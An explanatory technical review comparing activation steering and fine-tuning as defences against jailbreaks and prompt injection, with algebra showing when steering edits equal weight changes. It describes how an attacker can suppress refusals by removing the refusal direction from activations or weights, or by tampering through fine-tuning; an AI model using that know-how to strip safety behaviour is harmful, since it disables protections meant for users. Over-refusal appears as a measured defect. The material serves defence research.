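# Activation steering and fine-tuning as defences for language models: how their robustness compares

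## What the two defences change, and what robustness means

Activation steering and fine-tuning both change how a language model behaves after its main training. Fine-tuning trains the model further, which changes its weights, the billions of stored numbers that turn input text into output text. Activation steering edits the model's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes as it processes a given text, and leaves the weights unchanged. Developers use both methods for many purposes, from setting a tone to making answers more truthful. When they use them as defences, they want the model to refuse harmful requests, even when someone tries hard to get an answer.

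Attacks on such a model take two main forms. A jailbreak gets a model to answer a request that its developer trained it to refuse. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in a web page or an email, and the model obeys them when it reads the text for an innocent user. A defence is robust if it keeps working when people try to defeat it. The comparison with fine-tuning matters mostly because a developer can build a steering defence in minutes and switch it off at once, but those advantages matter little if the first person who studies the defence can defeat it.

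### One token through one layer

A language model cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each one into a list of numbers, usually several thousand long. The list then passes through a stack of layers, a few dozen in most models. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, write what one layer does to one token as two additions:

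x̃ = x + Attn(x₁, …, xᵢ)

x_next = x̃ + MLP(x̃)

Here x is the list for the token at position i as it enters the layer. The attention part, Attn, takes in that token and all the tokens before it, computes a new list from them, and adds it to x. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) is a small neural network that works on the one token alone and adds a further list. The result goes to the next layer. After the last layer the model converts the list into a probability for every token it could write next. (The equations leave out some details, such as the rescaling of the list between steps.)

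The running total x is the residual stream, and its value at a given layer and token is an activation. The weights are matrices, or grids of numbers, inside Attn and MLP that multiply the incoming activations. The weights are the same for every user and prompt, while the activations depend on the text and last only as long as the run. Changing a weight matrix changes what its layer adds to the stream, whereas steering changes the stream directly, and every later layer computes from the altered value.

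### Making a steering vector

Steering needs a direction to push in, and the usual way to find one is to compare averages. Arditi and colleagues ran 128 harmful instructions and 128 harmless ones through a chat model, recorded the activations at a given layer, averaged each group, and subtracted:

r = (average activation on harmful instructions) − (average activation on harmless instructions)

If an activation had only three numbers, with a harmful average of (4, 1, 2) and a harmless average of (1, 1, 2), then r would be (3, 0, 0), because the averages differ only in the first number. In a real model the difference spreads over thousands of numbers, but the arithmetic is the same. The researchers calculated r for every layer and for several token positions just after the instruction, which gave them a large set of candidate vectors. They kept the one that, on held-out prompts, suppressed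 refusal when they removed it and caused refusal when they added it, with little change to anything else. This vector is the refusal direction, and they found one in each of 13 open chat models.

Other recipes differ mainly in the prompts. Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, used pairs of multiple-choice prompts. The two prompts in a pair contain the same question but end in different answer letters, one showing the behaviour and the other its opposite, so most of what the prompts share cancels in the subtraction. Averaging over hundreds of pairs reduces the noise. *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) describes an older recipe that uses a single pair. Another recipe replaces the average with principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which the differences vary most. *Understanding (Un)Reliability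 of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025) reports that the vectors' effects vary a good deal between behaviours and are sometimes counterproductive.

### Adding, removing and gating

The simplest edit is to add the vector:

x′ = x + αr

The number α sets the strength of the steering. With α = 1, adding the vector (3, 0, 0) to an activation of (2, 5, 1) gives (5, 5, 1). Panickssery and colleagues add their vector at one layer, to every token after the user's prompt. They had to limit α because large values reduced the quality of the text.

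The opposite edit removes a direction:

x′ = x − r̂(r̂·x)

Here r̂ is r scaled to length one, and r̂·x measures how much of x lies along it. In the example, removing the direction turns (2, 5, 1) into (0, 5, 1). Arditi and colleagues do this at every layer and every token, so the direction never appears in the residual stream. A defender would add the refusal direction, and an attacker who can reach the activations would remove it.

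Plain addition, used as a defence, acts on every prompt, including harmless ones. With the refusal direction added, one of the models in the same study declined to list the health benefits of yoga, saying that yoga could be dangerous. *PatchBench* (2026) includes unconditional refusal steering as a control, to illustrate how much it harms answers to benign prompts. Gated steering is the usual remedy. *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering* (2024) describes a second vector, the condition vector. The software compares the current activation with this vector and applies the refusal vector only when the condition holds. Haider (2026), in *GAPS*, gates individual numbers within the activation, changing each one only where its current value fits the undesired concept better than the desired one. Gating makes steering usable on ordinary traffic, but a harmful prompt that does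 not trigger the gate is not steered.

### Fine-tuning, adapters and LoRA

Fine-tuning adjusts the weights of an already trained model to make certain outputs more likely. For safety, a developer may train the model on harmful requests paired with refusals, or may collect people's preferences between answers and train it towards the preferred ones. For each batch of examples, the training software computes a gradient, which describes how a small change in each weight would affect the result, and adjusts the weights accordingly. Full fine-tuning can change every weight. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) reports that fully fine-tuning GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights, takes 1.2 terabytes of GPU memory, and that each version requires storing a separate 350-gigabyte copy.

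An adapter is a small trained module that a developer adds to a model whose original weights stay fixed. The older kind adds extra layers inside each block of the model. These layers are small, but they run in sequence with the rest of the model, which slows it down. On GPT-2 medium, Hu and colleagues measured 20 to 30 per cent more time for single short requests, but only 2 to 3 per cent more for large batches.

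LoRA, or low-rank adaptation, is an adapter that avoids the delay. It learns a correction to an existing weight matrix W, in the form of a product of two thin matrices:

W′ = W + BA

A square matrix in GPT-3 with 12,288 rows and columns holds about 151 million numbers. At rank 4, B has 12,288 rows and 4 columns, A has the reverse shape, and together they hold about 98,000. The rank is the number of independent directions in which the correction can change the output, and Hu and colleagues found that a rank of one or two could be enough. Their GPT-3 correction took up 35 megabytes instead of 350 gigabytes, and training memory fell to 350 gigabytes. B starts at zero, so training begins from the unaltered model. After training, a developer can add BA to W and store the sum, so the model runs as fast as before, and can subtract BA to recover the original.

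### What each defence costs

A steering vector takes even less compute to build, because it needs no gradients. Panickssery and colleagues made one for Llama 2 7B in under five minutes on one GPU, while fine-tuning the same model on 1,000 examples took ten minutes on two. This is a modest saving in absolute terms, measured on a small model and a tiny training set, and the steering time excludes the trial and error of choosing a layer and a strength.

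Serving a steered model adds little computation. For an activation of D numbers, the edit takes about D additions per token, and Haider estimates that his gates need computation of the same order. However, the serving software has to support the edit, while a fully fine-tuned model, or one with LoRA merged in, is an ordinary weights file that needs no special support. Providers can also keep LoRA adapters separate and serve thousands of them from one base model, which is the purpose of *S-LoRA* (2023).

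An operator can reverse steering by no longer applying it, LoRA by unloading or subtracting the adapter, and full fine-tuning by restoring a saved copy of the old weights. With embedded steering, the developer writes the edit permanently into the weights, so the defence is part of the model file but can no longer be switched off. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) treats removing a direction at run time and removing it by editing the weights as having the same effect but belonging to different threat models.

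### Steering as a form of adaptation

In *From Weights to Activations*, Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026) argue that steering and fine-tuning are both forms of adaptation, although most researchers have treated steering as a tool for studying models and fine-tuning as the tool for changing them. They define adaptation by its result, as "any systematic method that reliably modifies model behavior to meet new requirements", whether the change happens in the weights, the input or the activations. They rate the methods on eight criteria, using earlier studies as evidence. A plus marks a strength commonly found in the literature, a minus marks a reported limitation or drawback, and a zero marks mixed or thin evidence. The ratings for steering cover vectors made by subtracting one set of activations from another.

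| Criterion | Full fine-tuning | Adapter layers | LoRA | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability: stable behaviour within the intended domain | + | + | + | + |
| Generalisation: works in settings absent from training | + | + | + | 0 |
| Specificity: leaves other behaviour alone | − | 0 | 0 | + |
| Compute efficiency | − | + | + | + |
| Data efficiency | − | − | 0 | + |
| Composability: combines with other adaptations | − | + | + | 0 |
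| Usability | − | − | − | 0 |
| Reversibility | − | + | + | + |

Ostermann and colleagues call the ratings indicative rather than definitive, and some are open to argument. They give full fine-tuning a minus for reversibility because going back means retraining from the base model, but a developer who kept the old file need only load it. The division between the columns is also less sharp than the table suggests. They count representation fine-tuning as steering, although it learns its edits to activations by gradient descent, just as an adapter learns its weights.

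None of the eight criteria involves an attacker, which is their main gap for comparing defences. Reliability comes closest, but it concerns ordinary variation in inputs, and a method can be steady on the prompts people normally write and still fail on a prompt built to break it. The authors warn that steering "does not by itself provide guarantees about robustness".

### What the attacker can reach

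How well a defence holds depends on what the attacker can do. A taxonomy from the US standards institute, NIST (2025), classifies attackers by their goals, capabilities and knowledge. Four levels of attacker access matter for steering and fine-tuning.

Some attackers can only write prompts, or plant text where the model will read it, and see the output. Any chatbot user can do this. A second kind of attacker also acts only through text but knows the model's internals. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) calls this knowledge white-box, meaning that the attacker has the architecture and weights, can observe activations, and can compute gradients. A third kind can alter activations during a run, which amounts to steering the model against its developer's wishes. A fourth can alter the weights, usually by fine-tuning. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues,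 2026) uses the word "tampering" for changes to either activations or weights.

Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) point out in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* that tampering is a realistic worry when a developer publishes the weights, when somebody leaks them, or when a company lets customers fine-tune a model through an online service. Customers of an online service can change the weights without ever seeing them, so the four levels do not strictly build on one another.

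A user cannot directly change either a steering edit or a model's weights by typing, so this protection is no reason to prefer steering to fine-tuning. Advocates of steering sometimes stress it, and it is a sound argument against prompting. *Antidistillation is Cheap* (2026), which is about stopping competitors from training on a model's outputs, argues that a user can contradict a written instruction but has no direct access to the residual stream. The user still has indirect influence, because the model computes every activation from the text, and an unusual prompt may produce one that steering's fixed push fails to turn into a refusal.

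Steering that exists only in the developer's serving software is not included in published weights, so anyone who downloads them has an undefended model from the start.

Attacks differ in effort as well as access. A fixed attack, typically a published list of jailbreak prompts, is prepared without regard to the defence under test. An adaptive attack is one that the attacker designs or searches for against that particular defence. Nasr and colleagues do not count a well-known automated attack as adaptive if it is run without adjustment. They also assume that the attacker has plenty of computing power, as is standard in computer security. Even an attacker with text-only access can adapt by trial and error. *BarrierSteer* (2026), which proposes a steering defence, warns against reading a near-zero success rate for fixed attacks as absolute robustness.

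### Measuring success and its price

The most common measure is the attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the attacker gets the wanted result. This rate depends on what counts as an attempt. If an attack works 5 per cent of the time and the attacker gets 20 independent tries at each request, at least one try will succeed for about 64 per cent of requests. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue that two success rates are comparable if they estimate quantities that can sensibly be compared and if each is a valid measurement of its quantity. They liken careless comparisons to comparing one drug's two-year survival rate with another's three-year rate.

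The validity of a robustness test depends heavily on how it determines whether an attack succeeded. The crudest method searches the reply for stock phrases such as "I'm sorry" and counts anything else as a success, including nonsense. Arditi and colleagues therefore report both a refusal score based on such phrases and a safety score, for which a second model classifies the reply as harmful or not. Other researchers use a harmfulness score from 0 to 1. The best known, from *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (2024), gives a refusal zero and scores any other reply on how specific and how convincing it is, with equal weight on each.

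Automated judges make mistakes. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compared six of them with human labels. On a set of 400 replies, the best judge, JADES, matched the human labels 92.3 per cent of the time, and the StrongREJECT method 89.5 per cent. The set came from the team that created JADES, which might favour it, though JADES also scored highest on another team's set. JADES wrongly marked 5.8 per cent of the failed attacks as successes. At that error rate, a defence that lets through 2 per cent of attacks would appear to let through nearly 8 per cent. Small measured gaps between two good defences may therefore come more from the judge's errors than from the defences.

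Refusing harmless requests, known as over-refusal, also makes a model less useful. To test for it, Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *XSTest*, wrote 250 safe prompts that resemble dangerous ones and 200 unsafe counterparts. For instance, a model should answer a question about killing a Python process (a running computer program) but not one about killing a person. They observe that a model that refuses everything "would be perfectly harmless but also completely useless". The invented figures below show how such a model would look in a results table where each defence faces 100 attacks and 100 harmless requests.

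| Invented defence | Attacks that succeed | Harmless requests refused | Harmless requests answered well |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | 2 | 95 |
| Refuses everything | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| Writes gibberish | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Refuses selectively | 8 | 5 | 91 |

The two useless defences score best if we measure only attack success. Measuring over-refusal as well lets us identify the one that refuses everything, but not the one that writes gibberish, because it never refuses. Only the last column distinguishes both from a useful defence, so a fair test also needs some measure of ordinary competence. Gibberish is a practical concern with steering because large values of α can make the text incoherent. The same problem arises when measuring an attacker's success. Hossain and colleagues count tampering as successful only if the model keeps most of its general ability, because a damaged model may comply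 with a harmful request without giving a useful answer.

Adjusting the strength of steering changes its success rate. *BarrierSteer* says that stronger steering resists more attacks but may also make the model refuse more harmless prompts. Comparing one success rate for steering with one for fine-tuning therefore means little unless both defences lead to about the same number of refusals on harmless prompts.

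### Form, robustness and evidence

*Adaptive Probe-based Steering for Robust LLM Jailbreaking* (2026) argues that a steering defence can hardly be stronger than one that uses fine-tuning against attackers who themselves steer, because steering "is essentially an adapter". If correct, this argument would settle much of the comparison in advance, but it conflates three questions that need different kinds of evidence.

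Comparing the two defences raises three questions. The first is whether they are equal in form, meaning that a steering edit computes the same thing as some small change to the weights. Algebra can answer this for each edit. The second is whether equal form would mean equal robustness. This is less obvious, because the form only determines which changes are possible, and two developers can arrive at very different values for the change, one by averaging activations and the other by training against examples of attacks. The third is how well each defence holds up when people attack both with the same access and the same effort. This would have to be measured even if the two were proved equal in form.

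## Theory: when a steering edit equals a weight change

For several common steering edits, one fixed change to the weights gives the same activations as the edit on every input, and the proofs take a few lines of algebra. For other edits, a weight change can match the activations only approximately or not at all.

The exact cases rest on a property of linear layers, the basic parts of a language model. A linear layer multiplies its input h by a weight matrix W and adds a fixed list of numbers b, the bias:

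y = Wh + b

An affine function multiplies its input by a matrix and adds a constant. Applying one affine function after another gives a third, which a single linear layer can compute. An affine edit to a linear layer's output can therefore be replaced by a change to the layer's weights and bias.

### Adding a constant vector

If a developer adds αr to the output of a linear layer, the result is Wh + b + αr, which is the old layer with b + αr as its bias. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Steering Works*, use this identity to write fine-tuning, LoRA and steering in one formula:

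y = (W + ΔW)h + (b + Δb)

Ordinary fine-tuning can change both a layer's weight matrix W and its bias b. Standard LoRA sets ΔW = BA and leaves b alone, while a steering vector changes only b. In a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, the steering vector has 4,096 adjustable numbers, compared with 32,768 for a rank-4 LoRA.

A plain steering vector is not equivalent to a small LoRA, because the LoRA term BAh scales with the activation h, while the steering term αr is the same for every activation. A LoRA could reproduce the vector's effect only if some part of h were nearly constant across tokens.

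The identity also holds in the residual stream, where developers usually steer. The output of the MLP's final linear layer is added to the stream, so adding αr to the stream after the MLP has the same effect as adding it to that layer's bias. The bias acts at every token, and Arditi and colleagues also add their refusal direction at every token.

Many current models, including Llama and Gemma, have no biases to change, as Goldwaser, Munn and colleagues (2025) note in *Equivalence of Context and Parameter Updates in Modern Transformer Blocks*. This explains an apparent contradiction in the literature. Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026) write in *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* that a constant offset "cannot be absorbed into weights", which is true for a model that contains only matrices. A developer can still add a bias to such a layer, but the serving software has to support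 it. In a Llama model, a steering vector is therefore equivalent to adding a very small adapter, not to changing the existing weights.

### Removing a direction

Removing a direction needs no biases. In the notation of the previous section, the edit is x′ = x − r̂(r̂·x), and Arditi and colleagues prove that a developer can get the same result by editing every matrix that writes to the residual stream. Let x_pre be the stream before one such matrix W adds its contribution, and let t be the input to W:

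x_post = x_pre + Wt

Removing the direction from the total gives the following, where r̂ᵀ is r̂ written as a row:

x′_post = x_pre − r̂(r̂ᵀx_pre) + (W − r̂r̂ᵀW)t

Now suppose that the developer has also removed the direction after every earlier addition. Then x_pre has no component along r̂, the middle term is zero, and what remains is

x′_post = x_pre + W′t, where W′ = W − r̂r̂ᵀW

The matrix W′ is W with the direction r̂ projected out, so its output has no component along r̂. The stream begins as the token's embedding, a list of numbers. If the embedding matrix has no component along r̂, the stream starts without one, and adding the outputs of projected matrices never introduces one.

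The condition about earlier additions is necessary. For example, suppose r̂ = (1, 0, 0) and a matrix adds (2, 2, 0) to a stream of (0, 3, 1). The run-time edit changes the total from (2, 5, 1) to (0, 5, 1). The weight edit makes the matrix add (0, 2, 0) instead, which also gives (0, 5, 1). But if an earlier matrix had not been edited and the stream were (1, 3, 1), the run-time edit would still give (0, 5, 1), while the weight edit would give (1, 5, 1).

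The developer therefore has to project the direction out of the token embeddings, any positional embeddings, the output matrices of attention and the MLPs, and any output biases. Mixture-of-experts models have many alternative MLPs, called experts, and use a few of them for each token. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* describes projecting the same direction out of each expert's matrix separately in one such model.

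Each matrix changes by −r̂(r̂ᵀW), a column vector times a row vector. This is a rank-one LoRA with B = −r̂ and A = r̂ᵀW, but it is computed from a formula rather than trained.

Glass and colleagues also embed partial removal, W′ = W − a·r̂r̂ᵀW, and amplification, W′ = W + a·r̂r̂ᵀW. These match a run-time edit to a single matrix's output, but not the same edit applied to the whole stream at every layer, because partial edits compound. For example, if an early layer writes 8 units along the direction and the run-time edit halves the total after each of three additions, the early layer's contribution falls to 4, then 2, then 1. The embedded edit halves that contribution only once, to 4. Full removal avoids this mismatch because the first edit removes the whole contribution, so later edits can't reduce it further.

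### Moving a probe's score to a target

A linear probe is a simple classifier that estimates from an activation how strongly some concept is present. Its score is w·x + b, where w is a learned direction and b is now a single number. A steering rule can use the score to decide how hard to push. *RAPTOR* (2026) describes a rule that calculates, for each activation, the strength needed to bring the score to a chosen target s. Without the threshold that the rule also includes (a later part of this section deals with thresholds), the edit is

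x′ = x + w(s − b − w·x)/‖w‖²

Here ‖w‖² is the sum of the squares of the numbers in w. The size of the push varies with the activation, so this looks like something that only run-time software could do. Multiplying out the bracket shows otherwise:

x′ = (I − wwᵀ/‖w‖²)x + w(s − b)/‖w‖²

I is the identity matrix, which leaves x unchanged. The edit multiplies x by I minus a rank-one matrix, then adds a fixed bias. An adapter with this matrix and bias fixed at the same values computes exactly the same activation.

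In a two-dimensional example, let w = (3, 4), b = 1 and s = 0, and let the activation be x = (−1, −2). The score is 3 × (−1) + 4 × (−2) + 1 = −10, and ‖w‖² is 25.

Steering applies the push with strength (0 + 10)/25 = 0.4. It adds 0.4 × (3, 4) = (1.2, 1.6), which gives (0.2, −0.4).

An adapter can make the same edit. Its matrix, I − wwᵀ/25, has rows (0.64, −0.48) and (−0.48, 0.36), and it maps x to (0.32, −0.24). Its bias is (−1/25) × (3, 4) = (−0.12, −0.16). Adding the two vectors gives (0.2, −0.4) again, which has the intended score of 0.6 − 1.6 + 1 = 0.

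This edit is more precise than adding a constant vector, which moves every activation's score by the same amount. *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* (2026) compares methods that solve for the target at each token with methods that match it only on average. Token scores had almost no spread under the per-token methods and varied much more widely under the others.

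Another edit with the same algebraic form removes a direction and then adds a fixed amount of it back. *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) reports that this can make some models, such as Hermes Eagle RWKV v5, write nonsense. An exact equivalent in the weights therefore doesn't guarantee that an edit works well.

### Merging an edit into existing weights

Being equal to an adapter is a weaker property than being equal to a change in the weights a model already has. An adapter can sit anywhere, including in the middle of the residual stream, but a developer can merge it only where there is a suitable matrix nearby. Zhu and Khalili (2026), in *WAQS*, work out when this is possible. Write the affine edit as Mx + c. If it acts on the output of a linear layer, the merged layer has

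W_new = MW and b_new = Mb + c

If it acts on the input of a linear layer, the merged layer has

W_new = WM and b_new = b + Wc

Edits to the residual stream are harder to write as weight changes. After an MLP, the stream is x̃ + MLP(x̃), so an edit that multiplies the stream by M must multiply both terms. The MLP's output matrix can absorb M, but x̃ arrives through the skip connection, which carries the stream past the layer unchanged and has no matrix. Zhu and Khalili conclude that such an edit generally has to run as an extra step.

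Adding a constant vector avoids the difficulty because it leaves x̃ unchanged. Removing a direction everywhere also avoids it, because earlier removals have already cleared that direction from the skip connection. Setting a probe's score at a single layer of the stream does not avoid it, so although this edit is exactly an adapter, a developer cannot in general merge it into that layer's matrices.

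Zhu and Khalili also ask which kinds of probe lead to affine edits. They consider steering that moves an activation in the direction in which a smooth score f rises fastest:

x′ = x + α∇f(x)

They prove that the edit is affine only if f is a polynomial of degree two or less. An affine edit requires an affine gradient ∇f, so the second derivatives of f must be constant, which is true only of these polynomials. With a linear score, the edit adds the same vector to every activation. With a quadratic score, the edit depends on the activation, but a suitable linear layer can still absorb it without extra computation. A probe with a more complicated score function, such as a small neural network, needs extra computation at every token, which software optimisation can't remove.

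There is also a much looser sense in which any edit at all equals a weight change. Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, studied how the text of a prompt alters what a model computes. Suppose that an activation a at the input of a matrix W changes by δ. Then this rank-one patch makes W treat the old activation as if it were the new one:

ΔW = (Wδ)aᵀ/‖a‖²

The weight patch ΔW works because aᵀa = ‖a‖², so (W + ΔW)a = W(a + δ). The algebra is the same whether δ comes from a prompt or from a steering vector. But ΔW contains a, so it suits only the token that produced a. For example, if W is the identity, a = (1, 0) and δ = (0, 1), the patched matrix correctly turns (1, 0) into (1, 1). However, it turns (2, 0) into (2, 2), where steering would give (2, 1), and leaves (0, 1) unchanged, where steering would give (0, 2).

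Goldwaser and colleagues extended the result to gated models without biases. They reproduced the effect of a prompt almost perfectly in two small Gemma models, but they had to calculate new patches for every token the models generated. A defence stored in a model's weights must use the same change for every token, so such results do not show that steering and fine-tuning are interchangeable.

### Small changes inside a gated MLP

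Fine-tuning usually changes many matrices at once, including some with nonlinear functions between them, where exact identities are rare. Adila, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts*, therefore ask a more modest question, which is whether small steering edits and small weight changes have similar effects. They study the gated MLP that most current models use:

GLU(h) = W_d(φ(W_g h) ⊙ W_u h)

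The matrices W_g and W_u turn the activation h into two longer lists of numbers, g and u. φ is a fixed nonlinear function applied to each number in g, and ⊙ multiplies two lists number by number. W_d then maps the product, m = φ(g) ⊙ u, back to the width of the residual stream.

First, let steering change the input h by a small amount Δh. Ignoring terms that contain the square of a small change, and writing φ′ for the slope of φ, the output changes by about

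W_d[φ′(g) ⊙ u ⊙ (W_g Δh) + φ(g) ⊙ (W_u Δh)]

Now leave h alone and let fine-tuning change the three matrices slightly. The output changes by about

W_d[φ′(g) ⊙ u ⊙ (ΔW_g h) + φ(g) ⊙ (ΔW_u h)] + ΔW_d m

The brackets have the same structure, with ΔW_g h in place of W_g Δh and ΔW_u h in place of W_u Δh. Only ΔW_d m has no counterpart, because it comes from changing the last matrix, which maps m to the output, and steering the MLP's input cannot change that matrix.

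The match is looser than Adila and colleagues' term "first-order equivalence" suggests. Fine-tuning can set ΔW_g and ΔW_u independently, whereas steering has a single Δh that would have to satisfy both W_g Δh = ΔW_g h and W_u Δh = ΔW_u h. In most models g and u are each longer than h, so there are more equations than unknowns, and usually no Δh satisfies them all. The expansion does show that the two methods act through the same two routes, and that steering the input misses a third route.

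### Why steering after the whole block covers more

Steering the MLP's output instead of its input can recover the missing term, ΔW_d m, if the edit is free to take any value. An edit that is a fixed matrix times the MLP's output cannot reproduce every change to W_d, because m has more dimensions than the output, so W_d discards some of the information in m.

Adila and colleagues recommend steering one step later, after the MLP's output has rejoined the residual stream. Edits at either point can add the same value, since both end in a sum. But a rule applied to the MLP's output can respond only to that output, while a rule applied after the block can also respond to what attention added and what came through the skip connection. In a small Llama model, the MLP's output was only 40 to 70 per cent as large as the whole block's output, depending on the layer.

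The advantage of steering after the block is clearest if W_d is zero. The MLP would then output zero for every token, so a rule that depended on its output could add only a constant. A rule applied after the block could still treat tokens differently.

However, an edit at the later site cannot always do everything that an edit at the earlier one can. To act on the MLP's contribution alone after the addition, a linear rule must first separate it from the stream's. Adila and colleagues prove that it can do so perfectly if the two contributions lie in subspaces (sets of directions) that share only the zero vector. They acknowledge that real activations rarely meet this condition, because each contribution tends to spread over all the available directions. For the general case, they derive the smallest possible relative error, which is a weighted average of sin²θ over a set of angles θ. The angles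 measure how differently the two sets of activations arrange the same examples. If the MLP keeps similar examples close together and dissimilar ones apart, as the stream does, the angles are small and so is the error.

### What each method can express alone

With steering placed after the block, it might seem that one method must contain the other. Adila and colleagues show in their Proposition 4.1 that neither does. They treat the MLP's internal features F(x) as fixed and allow two changes, a matrix ΔW added to the output weights W₂ and a linear steering edit S applied after the block:

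ĝ(x) = (I + S)(x + (W₂ + ΔW)F(x))

If S is zero, the edit is fine-tuning of the output weights, which can combine the features F(x) in any proportions but leaves the term x unchanged. If ΔW is zero, the edit is steering, which can rescale and mix the numbers in the sum x + W₂F(x) but must transform x and W₂F(x) in the same way.

In their example, the output has two coordinates, and the base model uses only the first. It computes (x + F(x), 0), where F is ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Fine-tuning can produce (x + α₁F(x), α₂F(x)), and steering can produce (β₁(x + F(x)), β₂(x + F(x))). Evaluating the first coordinate at two values of x shows the difference.

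| First number of the output | x = 2 | x = −2 |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 4 | −2 |
| After fine-tuning | 2 + 2α₁ | −2 |
| After steering | 4β₁ | −2β₁ |

Steering with β₁ = ½ halves the base model's outputs, from 4 and −2 to 2 and −1. Fine-tuning can't do this, because the feature is zero at x = −2 and the output there stays at −2 whatever α₁ is. Fine-tuning can switch the feature off by setting α₁ = 0, which gives outputs of 2 and −2. Steering can't produce these outputs, because β₁ would have to be ½ for the first input and 1 for the second.

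Using both methods removes the restriction. To get Ax + BF(x) for chosen matrices A and B, set I + S = A and W₂ + ΔW = A⁻¹B. This works whenever A has an inverse, and almost all square matrices do. The published proof inverts A − I at this step, but the matrix to invert is A.

The proposition holds F fixed, so it does not show that steering and fine-tuning express different functions in general. Full fine-tuning can also change the weights that produce F and adjust later layers to compensate. In the example, if the model had a second feature equal to ReLU(−x), fine-tuning could rebuild x as ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) and then rescale it freely. The proposition also allows stronger steering than usual, because S is a whole matrix, while most steering defences use a single direction. It does show that steering after a block is not just a restricted way of tuning that block's output weights.

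### How much rank a full imitation needs

LoRA is also restricted, by its rank. Zeng and Lee (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Low-Rank Adaptation*, ask how high the rank must be for LoRA to turn one model into another exactly. They begin with a frozen model that is nothing but L square matrices multiplied together, and a target that is a single matrix. Let E be the difference between the target and the product. A correction of rank R in each layer can make up a total difference of rank up to RL, so under mild conditions an exact match is possible when

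R ≥ rank(E)/L

with the right-hand side rounded up. If R is lower, the smallest possible error is the (RL + 1)th singular value of E. (Singular values measure the sizes of the separate rank-one pieces that make up a matrix, from largest to smallest.) LoRA in effect repairs the RL largest pieces of the difference and leaves the rest.

For ReLU networks, Zeng and Lee use each group of M frozen layers to match one layer of the target. They choose biases large enough to keep the inner ReLUs active, so each group acts as a product of matrices, as in the simple case. Matching two unrelated networks of width D then requires weight changes of rank at most D/M. For a width of 16 and four layers matching two (M = 2), this bound is 8, and in their experiments the error fell to almost zero once the rank reached 8.

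A LoRA update with a rank of about half the embedding size is enough to make a transformer imitate any other of the same shape. With 4,096 numbers per token, that would be a rank of 2,048. At this rank, B and A together contain as many numbers as the square matrix they correct, so LoRA no longer reduces the number of values to train. An arbitrary target requires this rank, but the requirement falls as the two models get closer. Removing one direction from a model changes each matrix by rank one, so the edited model is very close to the original.

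These theorems prove only that suitable adapters exist, and training might not find them. They also allow the biases to change, which standard LoRA does not. The most serious problem for this comparison is that the transformer result leaves out skip connections to simplify the analysis. In the work of Adila and colleagues, the skip connection is what separates steering from tuning the output weights. The theorems are a good guide to how LoRA's expressive power grows with rank, but they do not prove that a high-rank LoRA can reproduce every steering edit in a real language model.

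### What breaks exact equality

An affine edit maps the midpoint of any two activations to the midpoint of their edited values, which gives a simple test of whether an edit is affine. If an edit fails the test for even one pair, no linear layer can absorb it.

Edits with gates or thresholds fail the test. The complete rule in *RAPTOR* sets the strength to the larger of zero and the calculated value, so it changes an activation only if its score is below the target. In the earlier example, this rule moves (−1, −2) to (0.2, −0.4) but leaves (1.4, 1.2) unchanged, because its score is already 10. The midpoint of the two original activations is (0.2, −0.4), which scores exactly zero, so the rule leaves it unchanged too. An affine function would have to send it to the midpoint of the two outputs, (0.8, 0.4).

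The threshold rules out LoRA and merging, but it does not rule out every adapter. The older kind of adapter has a nonlinear function inside, and one with a single ReLU computes this rule exactly:

x′ = x + w·ReLU((s − b − w·x)/‖w‖²)

A gate that switches a full-strength vector on or off is harder for a ReLU adapter to imitate. The gate's output jumps at the threshold, while the adapter's output is continuous and can only approximate the jump with a steep slope. Some gates also use information from elsewhere in the text. AdaSteer, which *PatchBench* tests, sets two strengths for each prompt, one for a direction that controls refusal and one for a direction that counteracts refusal on harmless requests. An adapter at a single layer works only on the current token's activation, so it cannot apply a strength chosen from the whole prompt unless that activation already carries the information.

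Edits applied only at chosen token positions also have no equivalent in a fixed weight change. Panickssery and colleagues add their vector only after the user's prompt. A bias that added the same vector would also change the prompt's activations, and attention would carry those changes into the answer. An operator could switch weights between reading the prompt and writing the answer, but that would again be an intervention at run time. The proof that removing a direction equals a weight change also assumes that the edit applies to every token.

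*Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering* (2026) describes how some methods rescale the steered activation to its original length, so that steering changes only its direction. This edit is not an affine function of the activation. For example, adding (0, 4) to the activations (3, 0) and (−3, 0) gives (3, 4) and (−3, 4), which have length 5, and rescaling these to length 3 gives (1.8, 2.4) and (−1.8, 2.4). An affine function would therefore send the midpoint of the original activations, (0, 0), to the midpoint of the results, (0, 2.4), but the rescaled edit leaves it at (0, 0) because its original length is zero.

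In practice, the rescaling may matter less than this suggests. Most current models normalise the length of the residual stream before each attention or MLP step, so the next step receives the same input with or without rescaling. Rescaling still affects later steps, because the same addition changes the direction of a short activation more than that of a long one.

The first-order comparison becomes unreliable for large edits, as Adila and colleagues acknowledge, although the identities for constant vectors, removed directions and probe scores hold at any strength. For example, a gated MLP reduced to single numbers, with every weight equal to 1 and φ set to the identity function, outputs h². At h = 2, the first-order formula predicts that a push of Δh adds 4Δh to the output. This is close for a push of 0.1 (0.4 predicted, 0.41 actual) but not for a push of 2 (8 predicted, 12 actual).

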